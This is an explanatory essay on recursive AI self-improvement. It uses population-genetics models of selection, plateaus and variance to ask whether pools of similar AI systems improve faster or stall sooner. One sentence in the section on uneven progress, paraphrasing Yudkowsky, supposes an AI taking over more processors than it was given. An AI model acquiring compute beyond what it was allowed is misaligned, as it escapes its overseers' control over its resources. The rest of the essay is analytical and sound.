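# Diversity and recursive self-improvement: whether a pool of similar AI systems improves faster or stalls sooner

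## What it means for a pool of AI systems to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the next round of improving. In the best-known version of the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers much more than Good's case. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to full automation and to arrangements in which people still do almost all the work, and it includes loops that soon stop improving as well as loops that keep accelerating.

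An intelligence explosion is the runaway case, in which progress keeps accelerating. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, offer a usable test of acceleration: each advance in capability, say one as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. (They use "intelligence explosion" a little more loosely themselves, and would also count a big speed-up that then held steady.)

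A self-improvement loop can run through many AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Good wrote about a machine, but the definition does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research and development system, consisting of the AI models that do research and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. Such a system is also closer to current practice, in which AI writes much of the code at leading companies while people still choose most research directions.

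When many systems take part, how alike they are matters. If they share most of their parts, an improvement to one may transfer to all the others with little extra work, but they may also all stop finding new improvements at around the same time.

### One round of the loop

A pool is the set of AI systems, programs, ideas or training data that supplies the next round of improvement. In each round, the pool produces variants, a test scores them, selection keeps the best, and copying spreads them. The next round's variants come from these copies.

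Autoresearch, a public project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is a very simple instance. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes the set-up. A coding agent (a language model running in a loop with tools) edits a single file, which holds a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is "validation bits per byte", a measure of how badly the small model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. The agent uses the score to accept or reject its edit, then proposes another. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) calls this hill climbing, meaning that the search only moves to a version that is better than the current one.

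Autoresearch by itself is a search loop and not yet a recursive one. In symbols, a round looks like this:

P(t+1) = Select[ P(t) ∪ V(t) ]

Here P(t) is the pool at round t and V(t) is the set of new variants. In autoresearch, one fixed language model produces V(t) in every round. In a recursive loop, the members of P(t) produce V(t), so a better pool proposes variants that are better or arrive sooner.

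A single round of self-improvement is not enough for recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When applied to its own code, it speeds itself up once and never improves again. He compares the difference between one-time and recursive improvement to two ways of using the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year accumulates money linearly, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls "recursive gain" positive when a system helps build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the successor needs less work for a further step of similar size or makes a bigger step with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

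Whether a pool improves itself also depends on what lasts from one round to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between a fix that vanishes when the task ends, a change that the system carries into later tasks, and a change to the procedure that generates and judges future changes. A model that corrects its own draft has done only the first of these, so the pool is no better afterwards.

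### What the members can have in common

An AI system's architecture is its design, meaning the type of neural network, the learning algorithm and the code that connects the parts. Its content is what it has learned or been given, such as knowledge, skills, code and data. The distinction was at issue in a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether AI progress would stay inside one project or spread across many.

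Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *From AGI to ASI*, by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" self-improvement changes code and designs. "Memetic" self-improvement works through reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs, software tools and stored notes. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess and Go, improved memetically, because its design stayed fixed while it learned from data it had generated itself. They also describe a "cooperative" form, in which division of labor frees resources that the group reinvests.

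The line between content and design is not sharp. A paper describing a better training algorithm is content for the agent that reads it, but the algorithm becomes part of the design of any successor trained with it.

A component is any part that several systems can share, such as weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), training data, a training method, or a tool. Systems can differ widely in how much they share.

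- Copies of one model have identical weights. They differ only in their instructions, in what they have seen since they started running, and in the chance involved in generating text.
- Different models on one base start from the same pretrained weights and diverge through later training. One may specialize in mathematics and another in programming.
- Separately trained models have no weights in common, but their developers may have used much the same data and methods. Genewein and colleagues describe the prevailing recipe: a large transformer (the standard neural network design for language models) trained to predict human-written data, then several stages of fine-tuning.

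A homogeneous pool has members that share most of their components. Diversity is how much the members differ in a particular respect, such as weights, outputs, ideas or errors. Two copies of a model have identical weights but may write different programs. If both programs use the same method, the pool has diverse outputs but not diverse ideas. Two separately trained models have different weights but may still fail on the same problems, in which case their errors are not diverse. In a search, the differences that matter are those that change what the pool tries or gets wrong.

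Developers can also add differences on purpose. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), several agents work on different parts of one training recipe and share a record of every trial's results. However, Genewein and colleagues remark that specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial, amounting to different prompts for the same generalist model.

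### How a search gets stuck

A search landscape is a set of possible designs, with a score for each and a rule for which designs are one step apart. Suppose some agents are tuning a training recipe with two settings. The optimizer, which is the procedure that updates the weights, is either A or B. The learning rate, which controls how large each update is, is low, medium or high. One step either switches the optimizer or moves the learning rate up or down one level. The scores below are invented, and lower is better.

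| | Low rate | Medium rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Optimizer B | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

In each round, an agent tests every recipe one step away and moves to the best of them if it beats the current one. An agent that starts with optimizer A at a high rate (1.08) moves to the medium rate (1.00). The neighboring recipes now score 1.06, 1.08 and 1.05, all worse, so it stops. It has reached a local optimum, a recipe that no single step improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. The best recipe in the table, B at a low rate, is two steps away, but both routes to it pass through a recipe worse than the current one.

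In a pool of ten agents, suppose nine start with A at a high rate and the tenth starts with B at a high rate, the worst recipe of all. After one round, the nine have reached 1.00 and the tenth has reached 1.05. If the pool now copies its best recipe to every agent, the tenth agent's recipe is replaced and all ten stay at 1.00 permanently. If the pool waits one more round, the tenth agent reaches 0.95, and copying its recipe brings the other nine there too. If all ten had started with the same recipe, changing when the pool copies would not have helped.

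The nine agents were exploiting, which means using trials to refine the best design at hand. Exploration means using trials on designs that look worse or whose value is still unknown. Every search has to divide its trials between the two, but exploitation usually looks like the better use of the next trial. *TrainExplorer* (2026) calls one possible result "strategy lock-in", in which an agent that trains language models keeps adjusting the first strategy it picked and leaves other workable ones largely unexplored.

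The toy example assumes a fixed step size, which language models don't have. An agent could change both settings at once, and then A at a medium rate would not be a local optimum. It could also rewrite the whole recipe. In practice, then, progress depends on which changes the model is likely to propose. *Bilevel Autoresearch* treats the model's knowledge as an implicit prior over promising changes, a built-in leaning toward some edits over others. A good prior avoids an enormous number of wasted trials. But copies of one model have the same prior, so if it steers one of them away from optimizer B, it will tend to steer all of them away. Designers can try to counteract this. For instance, the system in *Large Discovery Models* lets the language model add new dimensions to the search when progress stalls.

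### Two kinds of bottleneck

A bottleneck is whatever currently limits progress, and people use the word for two conditions that call for different remedies.

A pool can lack new variants to select from even when its machines are running and its test works. Further trials then only turn up designs that the pool has already tried or that are no better. The nine agents above are in this position. With twice the computers, they would confirm twice as fast that 1.00 beats its neighbors, but they would not find a better design.

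A pool can also have plenty of promising variants but too little compute, energy, time, or trustworthy testing to make use of them. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), agents revise the code and data of a training recipe for a model with 30 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Every trial is a complete run of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. A loop like this can't count on retries that take little time or compute, whereas a bad guess in Autoresearch takes only five minutes.

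Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers both conditions in its discussion of how AI progress might stall. Further progress might require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer, or it might be limited by chips, electricity or the connections between machines.

The test is also an input, though it is easy to forget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and describes the evaluator, meaning whatever turns a candidate into a quality score, as the one bottleneck that recurs everywhere. If the score is unreliable, a pool can't reliably choose which variants to keep, however many it generates.

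More diversity can plausibly relieve a shortage of variants, but it does not produce more chips. The two conditions also interact, because when each trial takes a lot of compute, using trials for exploration leaves the pool fewer for refinement.

### Does sharing speed improvement or stall it?

The case for sharing is that AI systems can pass on what they learn in ways that people cannot. Developers can copy a system exactly, including what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues add that instances of the same kind can exchange even the raw learning signal, such as averaged gradient updates (the adjustments to the weights that training computes). If a hundred systems each discover one improvement and they share their components, each can end up with all hundred, provided that the improvements work together, whereas incompatible systems would each have only their own. Because the loop is recursive,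 the gains arrive early enough to help find the next ones.

The case against sharing is that a hundred similar systems won't make a hundred different discoveries. Many of them will find the same improvement, which leaves the pool with less to share. They may also all stop at the same local optimum, as the nine agents did. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialized systems over general ones, on the grounds that a system focused on a narrow task can usually gain more on it than one that also has to handle unrelated tasks. It compares general systems to generalist organisms, which carry traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. If this is right, a pool of identical generalists gives up some of the gains from specialization. Copying can also do harm by ending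 a line of work that looks unpromising just before it succeeds, as happened to the tenth agent.

Roughly, each member's gain in a round is the number of distinct improvements the pool finds, multiplied by the fraction that the member can use. In a homogeneous pool, that fraction should be high, but the number may be low. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a homogeneous pool finds three distinct improvements and every member can use all of them, so each gains three. In a varied pool that finds ten, a typical member gains only two if it can use a fifth of them, but five if it can use half. The two claims are therefore logically compatible, and the dispute is over how large the two quantities are and how they change as the easy improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups owe their collective intelligence mainly to working in parallel and to diversity through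 specialization, and they call it an open research question how far a collective built from one language model can achieve something similar.

Only fairly strict comparisons could show whether a pool of similar systems improves faster or stalls sooner. The two pools should get the same compute, number of trials and test, and differ only in how alike their members are. Their members should also be about equally good at the start, because a mixed pool may do better only because it contains one stronger model. It would help to vary how much the members share separately from how alike they are, by testing a uniform pool that shares everything, a uniform pool that shares nothing, and the same two versions of a varied pool.

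Pools should be compared by their progress over time, not just their final scores. If the homogeneous pool leads throughout, the benefits of sharing outweigh those of diversity. If it leads early but the varied pool later overtakes it, similar systems both improve faster and stall sooner, and the better choice depends on whether the loop runs long enough for the varied pool to catch up. Researchers can test why a pool has stalled by giving it more compute, then separately adding a few unfamiliar variants instead. If compute alone restarts progress, the pool stalled because it lacked compute, not because its members were too similar.

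## Why selection brings fast gains, then a plateau, then a jump

Population geneticists have spent a century working out how fast a population improves under selection and when it stops improving. They studied genes, livestock and bacteria, so applying their results to pools of AI systems is an analogy, and it fails in several places. But their starting point applies exactly, because it is only arithmetic about copying.

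### Selection uses up the differences it works on

In an invented pool of four AI systems that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test, each system is replaced by as many copies as its score. The next pool has ten members, including four copies of the best system and only one of the worst, and the average score rises from 2.5 to 3.0. Two more rounds of copying raise it to 3.33 and then 3.54. The gains shrink from 0.50 to 0.33 to 0.21 as the best system makes up more of the pool, and the average can never pass 4 because copying alone creates no new system.

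In 1970 the geneticist George Price published a general formula for such changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

In this equation, z is a member's score, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the pool. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how strongly higher scores go with more copies. The Δz on the right is the difference between a member's score and the average score of its copies, and E is the average over the pool. The average score changes because higher-scoring members leave more copies and because copies differ from their originals.

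In the example the copies are exact, so only the covariance term contributes to the gain. In the first round the covariance is 1.25 and the average member leaves 2.5 copies, so the gain is 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.5. If all four systems had the same score, the covariance and the gain would both be zero, however strong the selection.

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, covers the case in which the score is fitness itself, meaning the number of copies or offspring. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely the members differ, so the formula becomes:

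Δw̄ = V_A / w̄

V_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the spread that comes from genes whose effects add up and that parents therefore pass on predictably. Exact copies inherit everything, so their V_A is the variance of w. In the example it falls from 1.25 to 1.00 to 0.69 over the three rounds, and the gains fall with it. Fisher's theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so harmful mutations or a worse environment can still lower average fitness.

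Breeders use a close relative of these formulas, R = h²S. R is the gain in one generation, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and h² (the heritability) is the fraction of the spread that offspring inherit. For AI systems, a noisy test lowers h². If half of the spread in scores is luck, choosing systems that scored ten points above average gains only about five. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, warns that the starting variances predict the response well for a few generations but are almost useless for predicting it over the long term. By the same logic, a pool's gains in the first few rounds are a poor guide to its gains many rounds later.

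Selection depletes the variance at a rate that depends on how the population reproduces. Lecture notes from ICTS, a theoretical science institute in Bangalore, show that selection barely reduces the variance when very many genes each have a tiny effect and mating keeps reshuffling them. The four systems above have no such reshuffling. They are copied whole, so when one loses, any good parts it had disappear with the rest.

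### Robertson's limit on the total gain

In a population of limited size, variation also disappears by accident. Each generation's genes are a random sample of the previous generation's, and a rare variant can fail to appear in the sample even if it is useful. N breeding animals carry 2N copies of each gene, and this random loss removes an average of 1/(2N) of the genetic variance per generation. (Strictly, N is the "effective" population size, the size of an idealized population that loses variation at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the head count.)

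Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, turned this into a limit on everything that selection can achieve. Suppose the first generation gains R₁. Gains are proportional to the variance, so if selection stays equally strong, each one is smaller than the last by a factor of 1 − 1/(2N). Adding them all up gives:

R_total = R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N × R₁

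With an effective population (N) of 50, selection can eventually achieve about 100 times the first generation's gain, or 2N. It gets halfway in about 70 generations, or 1.4N. These figures assume weak selection on genes with additive effects, and no new mutations. Robertson found that the total can approach 4N times the first generation's gain for rare variants under strong selection, and can be larger still for rare recessive genes.

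Behind the limit is the chance that a useful variant survives long enough to spread. For a variant with frequency q and selective advantage s, Robertson used an expression from the geneticist Motoo Kimura for the chance that it eventually takes over the whole population:

u(q) = (1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

With no advantage, the chance is q. Once Nsq exceeds 2, selection achieves more than 93% of the possible improvement. A useful but rare variant is therefore fairly safe in a large population but is often lost from a small one.

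Robertson also calculated how much future improvement is lost when a population briefly shrinks. Suppose good variants each have a frequency of 5% and a breeder restarts the population from a single pair. The pair carries four copies of each gene, and the chance that none of the four is the good variant is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. On average, restarting from one pair removes 86% of the further improvement that selection could have got from such genes. Two more generations of single pairs remove only about half of what remains, because any variant that survived the first restart is now common. Robertson concluded that breeders can maintain a highly selected strain with fewer animals than an unselected one, whose useful variants may still be rare. If the analogy holds, copying one winner to every machine reduces the later improvement of a pool of AI systems most when it happens early, while many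 of the good ideas exist in only one or two systems.

Harsh selection involves a similar trade-off. Breeding from only a few extreme individuals increases short-term gain but reduces long-term gain, as *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* explains. Robertson calculated that when breeders select animals on each animal's own measurements, they achieve the largest eventual gain by breeding from half of the population in each generation.

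Breeding experiments fit the theory fairly well. CSHL Press' *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, a web supplement to a textbook, compares the gain after 50 generations with the gain in the first generation in a range of experiments. The results lie just below Robertson's prediction, because selection as well as chance reduces the genetic variation. Allowing for new mutations makes little difference over so short a time.

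A plateau can occur while useful variation remains. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, fruit flies selected for resistance or sensitivity to alcohol diverged for 25 generations and then almost stopped responding. A line of quail selected for body weight also leveled off near generation 25, but Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* reports that the limit disappeared after the diet improved, so the quail still had useful variation but had been held back by their diet. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* mentions mouse lines that stalled at generations 20 to 25, possibly because natural selection counteracted the breeders' selection. The Longshanks mice were still improving steadily at generation 17, with an effective population of only 46 and an expected limit at around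 90 generations.

### A pool with twenty slots

An invented example shows what a pool loses when its systems are alike. Suppose an AI system has 20 component slots, such as an optimizer, a data mix and a memory tool, and developers have five variants for each slot. Each variant's effect on the score is drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the effects add up. The best of five draws averages about 1.163, so a system with the best variant in every slot should score about 23.3 points (20 × 1.163) higher than one with randomly chosen parts.

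Now suppose that every system in the pool has the same parts in 15 of the slots, so that only five slots still vary. Selection can then gain only 5 × 1.16, or about 5.8. If each trial measures one variant exactly, the pools compare like this:

| Pool | Slots that vary | Trials needed | Expected gain | Gain per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 20 | 100 | 23.3 | 0.23 |
| Uniform | 5 | 25 | 5.8 | 0.23 |

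After 25 trials, the two pools should have gained the same amount. The uniform pool then stops improving, while the varied pool still has three quarters of its improvement ahead. Uniformity alone makes a pool stall sooner without making it improve faster. If similar systems do improve faster, the cause must be something else, such as how easily they can copy gains from one another.

It also matters how the 15 slots became identical. If someone filled them at random, the pool has given up about 17.4 points. If earlier selection filled them with the best variants, the pool already has those points and has little left to gain. Robertson suggested a way to tell the difference in livestock: a population that gets halfway to its limit in well under N generations has perhaps kept all its good variants, rather than losing some by accident.

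New variants restart progress, but some kinds help much more than others. Testing five more variants in each of the 20 slots takes another 100 trials and raises the expected total gain to about 30.8, since the best of ten draws averages 1.54. The gain per new trial is 0.075, about a third of the earlier rate. A breakthrough is a discovery that makes a run of further improvements possible. If one opens ten new slots with five variants each, testing these variants adds an expected 11.6 points in 50 trials, which is the original rate of 0.23 per trial.

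All of this assumes that the variants' effects are additive. If variants interact, testing one slot at a time can miss the best combination, and there are 5²⁰ combinations (about 95 trillion).

### Plateaus that end in jumps

In the slot example, a pool that has run out of variants stays where it is, but real populations sometimes start improving again. *The limits to artificial selection for body-weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) describes a line of mice that stayed near 32 g for twelve generations after apparently reaching its limit. Between generations 43 and 44, the average weight jumped to 35 g, and it stayed at about that level for another ten generations.

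Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell developed a theory of such histories in the late 1990s. In what they call epochal evolution, average fitness stays flat for long periods and rises in short bursts. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) gives a small example. Each individual is a string of 30 zeros and ones, in three blocks of ten. A string earns a point for each block that is entirely correct, and nothing for a block with even one wrong bit. The population starts with 250 random strings. Strings reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each bit has a 0.5% chance of flipping in every generation.

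Out of about a billion possible strings, about 3.1 million score 1, 3,069 score 2, and one scores 3. In the run that Crutchfield and van Nimwegen show, the whole population scored 0 until around generation 20, when a string with one complete block appeared and its descendants quickly took over. The second complete block appeared around generation 60 and the third around generation 170.

During a plateau, the strings keep changing even though the best score doesn't. Mutations in the unfinished blocks don't lower a string's score, so the population drifts through a huge set of equally good strings until one member reaches a rare "portal" to a higher score. Each jump also reduces diversity, because nearly every string soon descends from the one that found the portal. Diversity then has to build up again through neutral mutations.

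A population can also be stuck at a local optimum. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (1999), van Nimwegen and Crutchfield find that populations escape orders of magnitude faster by drifting along neutral paths than by crossing a valley of worse designs. If a valley is the only way out, the waiting time grows roughly exponentially with its width, measured in mutations, and depends much less on its depth. Only a few mutants enter the valley, where they leave few descendants, and one of their lines has to pick up all the remaining mutations before it dies out. If a pool evolved this way in the earlier example of the two-setting training recipe, the main obstacle would be that the best recipe was two changes away, rather than that the recipes in between scored slightly worse.

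Crutchfield and van Nimwegen also describe landscapes with several portals and little chance of going back. In one such landscape, setting the first five bits to all ones leads to one series of improvements, and setting them to all zeros leads to another. The portal the population finds first largely determines which improvements it can reach later. A pool that copies each winner to every member commits all its members to the same series of improvements.

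### Landscapes with many peaks

How often a search meets local optima depends on how much the components interact. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model makes this adjustable. A design has N components (N no longer stands for population size), each in state 0 or 1. Each component's contribution, f_i, depends on its own state and on the states of K others. A random draw sets the contribution for every combination of those states, and the score is the average contribution:

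F = (1/N) × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

With K = 0, each component has a best state whatever the states of the others, as in the slot example, so the landscape has a single peak. With K = N − 1, changing any component redraws every component's contribution to the score, so neighboring designs have unrelated scores. A design is a local optimum if it scores higher than all N of its neighbors, which happens by chance for one design in N + 1. With 20 components, about 50,000 of the roughly one million designs are local optima.

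Climbing also slows quickly on such a landscape. Each move to a randomly chosen better neighbor roughly halves the share of neighbors that are better still, so the next improvement takes about twice as many trials. A search can therefore improve fast at first and then plateau, even when most possible designs remain untried.

Crutchfield and van Nimwegen doubt that randomly generated landscapes describe living things well. Interactions between genes evolved, so they may look nothing like random ones. The same doubt applies to AI systems, perhaps more strongly, because engineers build many parts to work independently. An engineer can usually replace an agent's search tool without retuning the optimizer. Settings within a training recipe interact more, since the best learning rate often depends on the optimizer and on how much data each update uses.

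### Bacteria that have not stopped improving

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known test of whether improvement has to level off, starting twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations. The populations began with almost no genetic variation, so selection has acted almost entirely on mutations that arose during the experiment.

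Early progress came in steps. *What is adaptation by natural selection* reports that single mutations had large effects for about the first 2,000 generations, after which improvement slowed substantially. To find out whether fitness was approaching a ceiling, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, tested two formulas that an earlier analysis had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations:

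- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve levels off at a fitness of about 1.70, while the power law keeps rising without limit. The team ran more than 1,100 new competitions between evolved bacteria and a reference strain, using samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbolic curve 1.3%. Neither formula had been fitted to data from the last 10,000 generations, when fitness rose by 2.7%. The power law had predicted 1.7% for that period and the hyperbolic curve 0.5%.

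Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalyzed the original measurements under two definitions of fitness, and the power law fitted slightly better than the hyperbolic curve under both. With the usual definition, the power law explains 70.1% of the variation in the measurements and the hyperbolic curve 68.2%. The power law's successful prediction of later gains is stronger evidence for it than its closer fit.

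Fitness can grow without limit yet so slowly that anyone who watched for only a decade could reasonably call it a plateau. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24. The bacteria made one gain of this size between generations 5,000 and 50,000. The next would take another 450,000 generations, or nearly 190 years at the present pace.

*What is adaptation by natural selection* describes a simple model that produces this kind of curve from two processes. A useful mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. Lineages with different useful mutations also compete, so one can drive out another, and the population then loses the second lineage's improvement. Fitness here means success in direct competition. As *The stagnation paradox* points out, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows separately. AI systems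 ranked only against one another could improve in the same limited sense.

The new measurements also leave out the experiment's most striking jump, in which one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The medium contains citrate, but neither the ancestor nor any other population can use it. Lenski and colleagues had to exclude the citrate-feeding population because the standard competition test no longer works on it. The power law therefore describes ordinary improvement in this environment and is little help in predicting how often a population will evolve something entirely new.

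### When new variants arrive fast enough

Lenski's bacteria kept improving because mutation kept supplying variants, which Robertson's formula ignores. The ICTS notes show what happens when mutation adds an amount of variance V_m in each generation:

V(t+1) = V(t) × (1 − 1/2N) + V_m

Losses and additions balance when V = 2N × V_m. From then on, improvement continues at a steady rate, proportional to that variance. Typical measurements put V_m at about a thousandth of the variance that comes from the environment. With an effective population of 50, the balance leaves a heritability of about 0.09, so selection makes little progress. With a population of 1,000, heritability stays at about two thirds, and selection may never reach a plateau. (The calculation assumes that selection itself doesn't use up much of the variance.)

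A completely uniform population can therefore still improve, though *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that it responds to selection after an initial delay. *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a meta-analysis of experiments on adaptation to temperature, found larger fitness gains in experiments that relied on new mutations (0.32) than in those that began with existing variation (0.05). The larger gains probably come from the organisms used rather than from starting uniform. Experiments that rely on new mutations typically use microbes, which have enormous populations and short generations, so they get far more mutations to select from.

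The supply of mutations can also be lopsided. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* describes 48 generations of selection on highly inbred, presumably identical worms. Selection for small size worked quickly, but selection for large size did not. Presumably, more of the available mutations made worms smaller than larger. Random edits to a working program are similarly lopsided, since most edits that have any effect break something.

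### Will AI improve in lumps?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress in AI would be uneven. Several of his reasons resemble the mechanisms above:

- The search landscape may be rough, with places where a few final changes turn a mediocre design into an excellent one. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) takes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as weak evidence for such a threshold.
- Improvements can cascade, each making the next easier to reach. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky's example is farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt and so to writing.
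- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did.
- Resources can pile up before anyone knows how to use them, which creates an overhang. An AI that is improving slowly on a thousand processors might find a way to take over or rent far more. Every later improvement to its code would then pay off across all of them.

Yudkowsky expected recursion to exaggerate any unevenness. He compared recursion to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom causes an average of k others to split. If k is even slightly below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, k was only 1.0006, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes. He thought a self-improving AI would likewise either stall or take off, and that steady, moderate growth would require an unlikely coincidence. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he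 accepted that most AIs would not take off, because a loop with flat or bounded output can stay stuck almost indefinitely.

Hanson replied that most innovation comes in many small pieces. His main example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext years ahead of everyone else, but its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thinks this is because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

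Hanson gave further evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), published by the research group AI Impacts. Citations are spread across papers similarly in every academic field, and the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. The performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He conceded that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a large single advance, but thought it no larger than earlier ones in computing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly finds the arguments for a large jump unconvincing, given how rare such jumps are in technology, but calls the question open.

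The citation evidence is weak because citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, which would make every field look equally smooth. Performance records, such as those for locomotives, are better evidence, although none of Hanson's examples involves a technology that does its own research. The two positions are also closer than they look. In the string example, every mutation flips a single bit, yet the score rises in jumps because a block adds nothing until all ten of its bits are correct. Small contributions add up to smooth progress only if each improves performance on its own. If most of them do, a varied pool has the advantage of collecting more of them. Otherwise, progress depends on whether any member finds the rare combination that opens up the next run of improvements.

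### Where the analogy with biology breaks down

An AI system can choose its edits, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. In Price's equation, edits enter through the term for differences between originals and copies. In living things, mutation usually makes this term negative because harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones. A competent AI researcher could make it positive, and then even a perfectly uniform pool would improve without selection. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* makes the related point that people examine a good idea to look for others near it, and can sometimes skip the search by grasping the general principle.

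In a recursive loop, the supply of variants may also change. Lenski's bacteria don't get better at generating mutations as they become fitter, although some of his populations evolved higher mutation rates and improved faster. A better AI system may well propose better changes, which would raise the equivalent of V_m each round. We can't determine from population genetics whether this would outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

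Variants that disappear from a herd are usually gone for good, but AI developers can store every version of a program and restore an old one in seconds. They can also often combine improvements from competing systems, whereas in Lenski's flasks of bacteria, one lineage's improvement is lost when another lineage wins. AI developers can therefore largely avoid the accidental loss Robertson analyzed, if they keep the discarded versions and have a reason to look at them again.

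Uniform AI pools are also worse off than uniform populations of bacteria. Mutations arise independently in each bacterium, so a million identical cells have a million separate chances of producing something new. Copies of one language model share the same prior, so many of their proposals will be the same. In Robertson's formula, a thousand copies may have an effective population size far below a thousand.

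## How shared components let improvements spread

Suppose one of 1,000 AI systems finds a better way to manage its memory, and the change adds 1 unit of performance to every system that adopts it. If all 1,000 belong to one compatible family, developers can copy the change to each system, for a total gain of 1,000 units. If they belong to ten incompatible families of 100, the family that made the discovery gains 100 units, but engineers have to rework the change for each of the other nine. If that takes effort equivalent to 60 units per family, each of the nine gains a net 40, and the total gain is 100 + 9 × 40, or 460 units.

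These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any number of systems (N) in F equal families, with an adaptation cost of c per family:

Total gain = N/F + (F − 1) × max(0, N/F − c)

The "max" is there because nobody will adapt a change for a family that would gain less than the work costs. With 1,000 systems, the totals are:

| Families | Systems in each | Total gain if adapting costs 60 | Total gain if adapting costs 6 |
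|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 940 | 994 |
| 5 | 200 | 760 | 976 |
| 10 | 100 | 460 | 946 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 886 |

When the cost of adapting an improvement, c, is 60, the improvement never spreads beyond a family of 50 systems, but when c is 6, incompatibility hardly matters. An AI coding agent that can rewrite a tool for another system in minutes lowers c, so progress in AI may weaken this argument for uniformity. Even when c is 60, ten families can match the single family if they make about 2.2 times as many distinct discoveries.

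Sharing has a larger effect when gains compound. Suppose ten families each find one improvement per round, and each improvement makes a system 1% more capable. If the families are compatible and all ten improvements differ, every system becomes about 10.5% more capable per round and is 7.3 times as capable after 20 rounds. Without sharing, each system would be 1.2 times as capable. If compatible families found only two different improvements per round between them, each system would still be 1.5 times as capable. Sharing a component also need not reduce variety the way selection does, because a system can adopt a new memory tool and keep everything else that makes it different.

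### The 2008 debate about sharing

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that this kind of sharing would mostly not happen. He was criticizing a scenario in which many different AIs, each expert in a few fields, trade knowledge and skills and take off together as an economy. He attributed this scenario to Hanson but admitted that he might have misread him.

Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could have only one skill. Human abilities draw on many mental parts working together, so he thought an AI that could do biology research would need machinery that could also learn many other jobs, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs.

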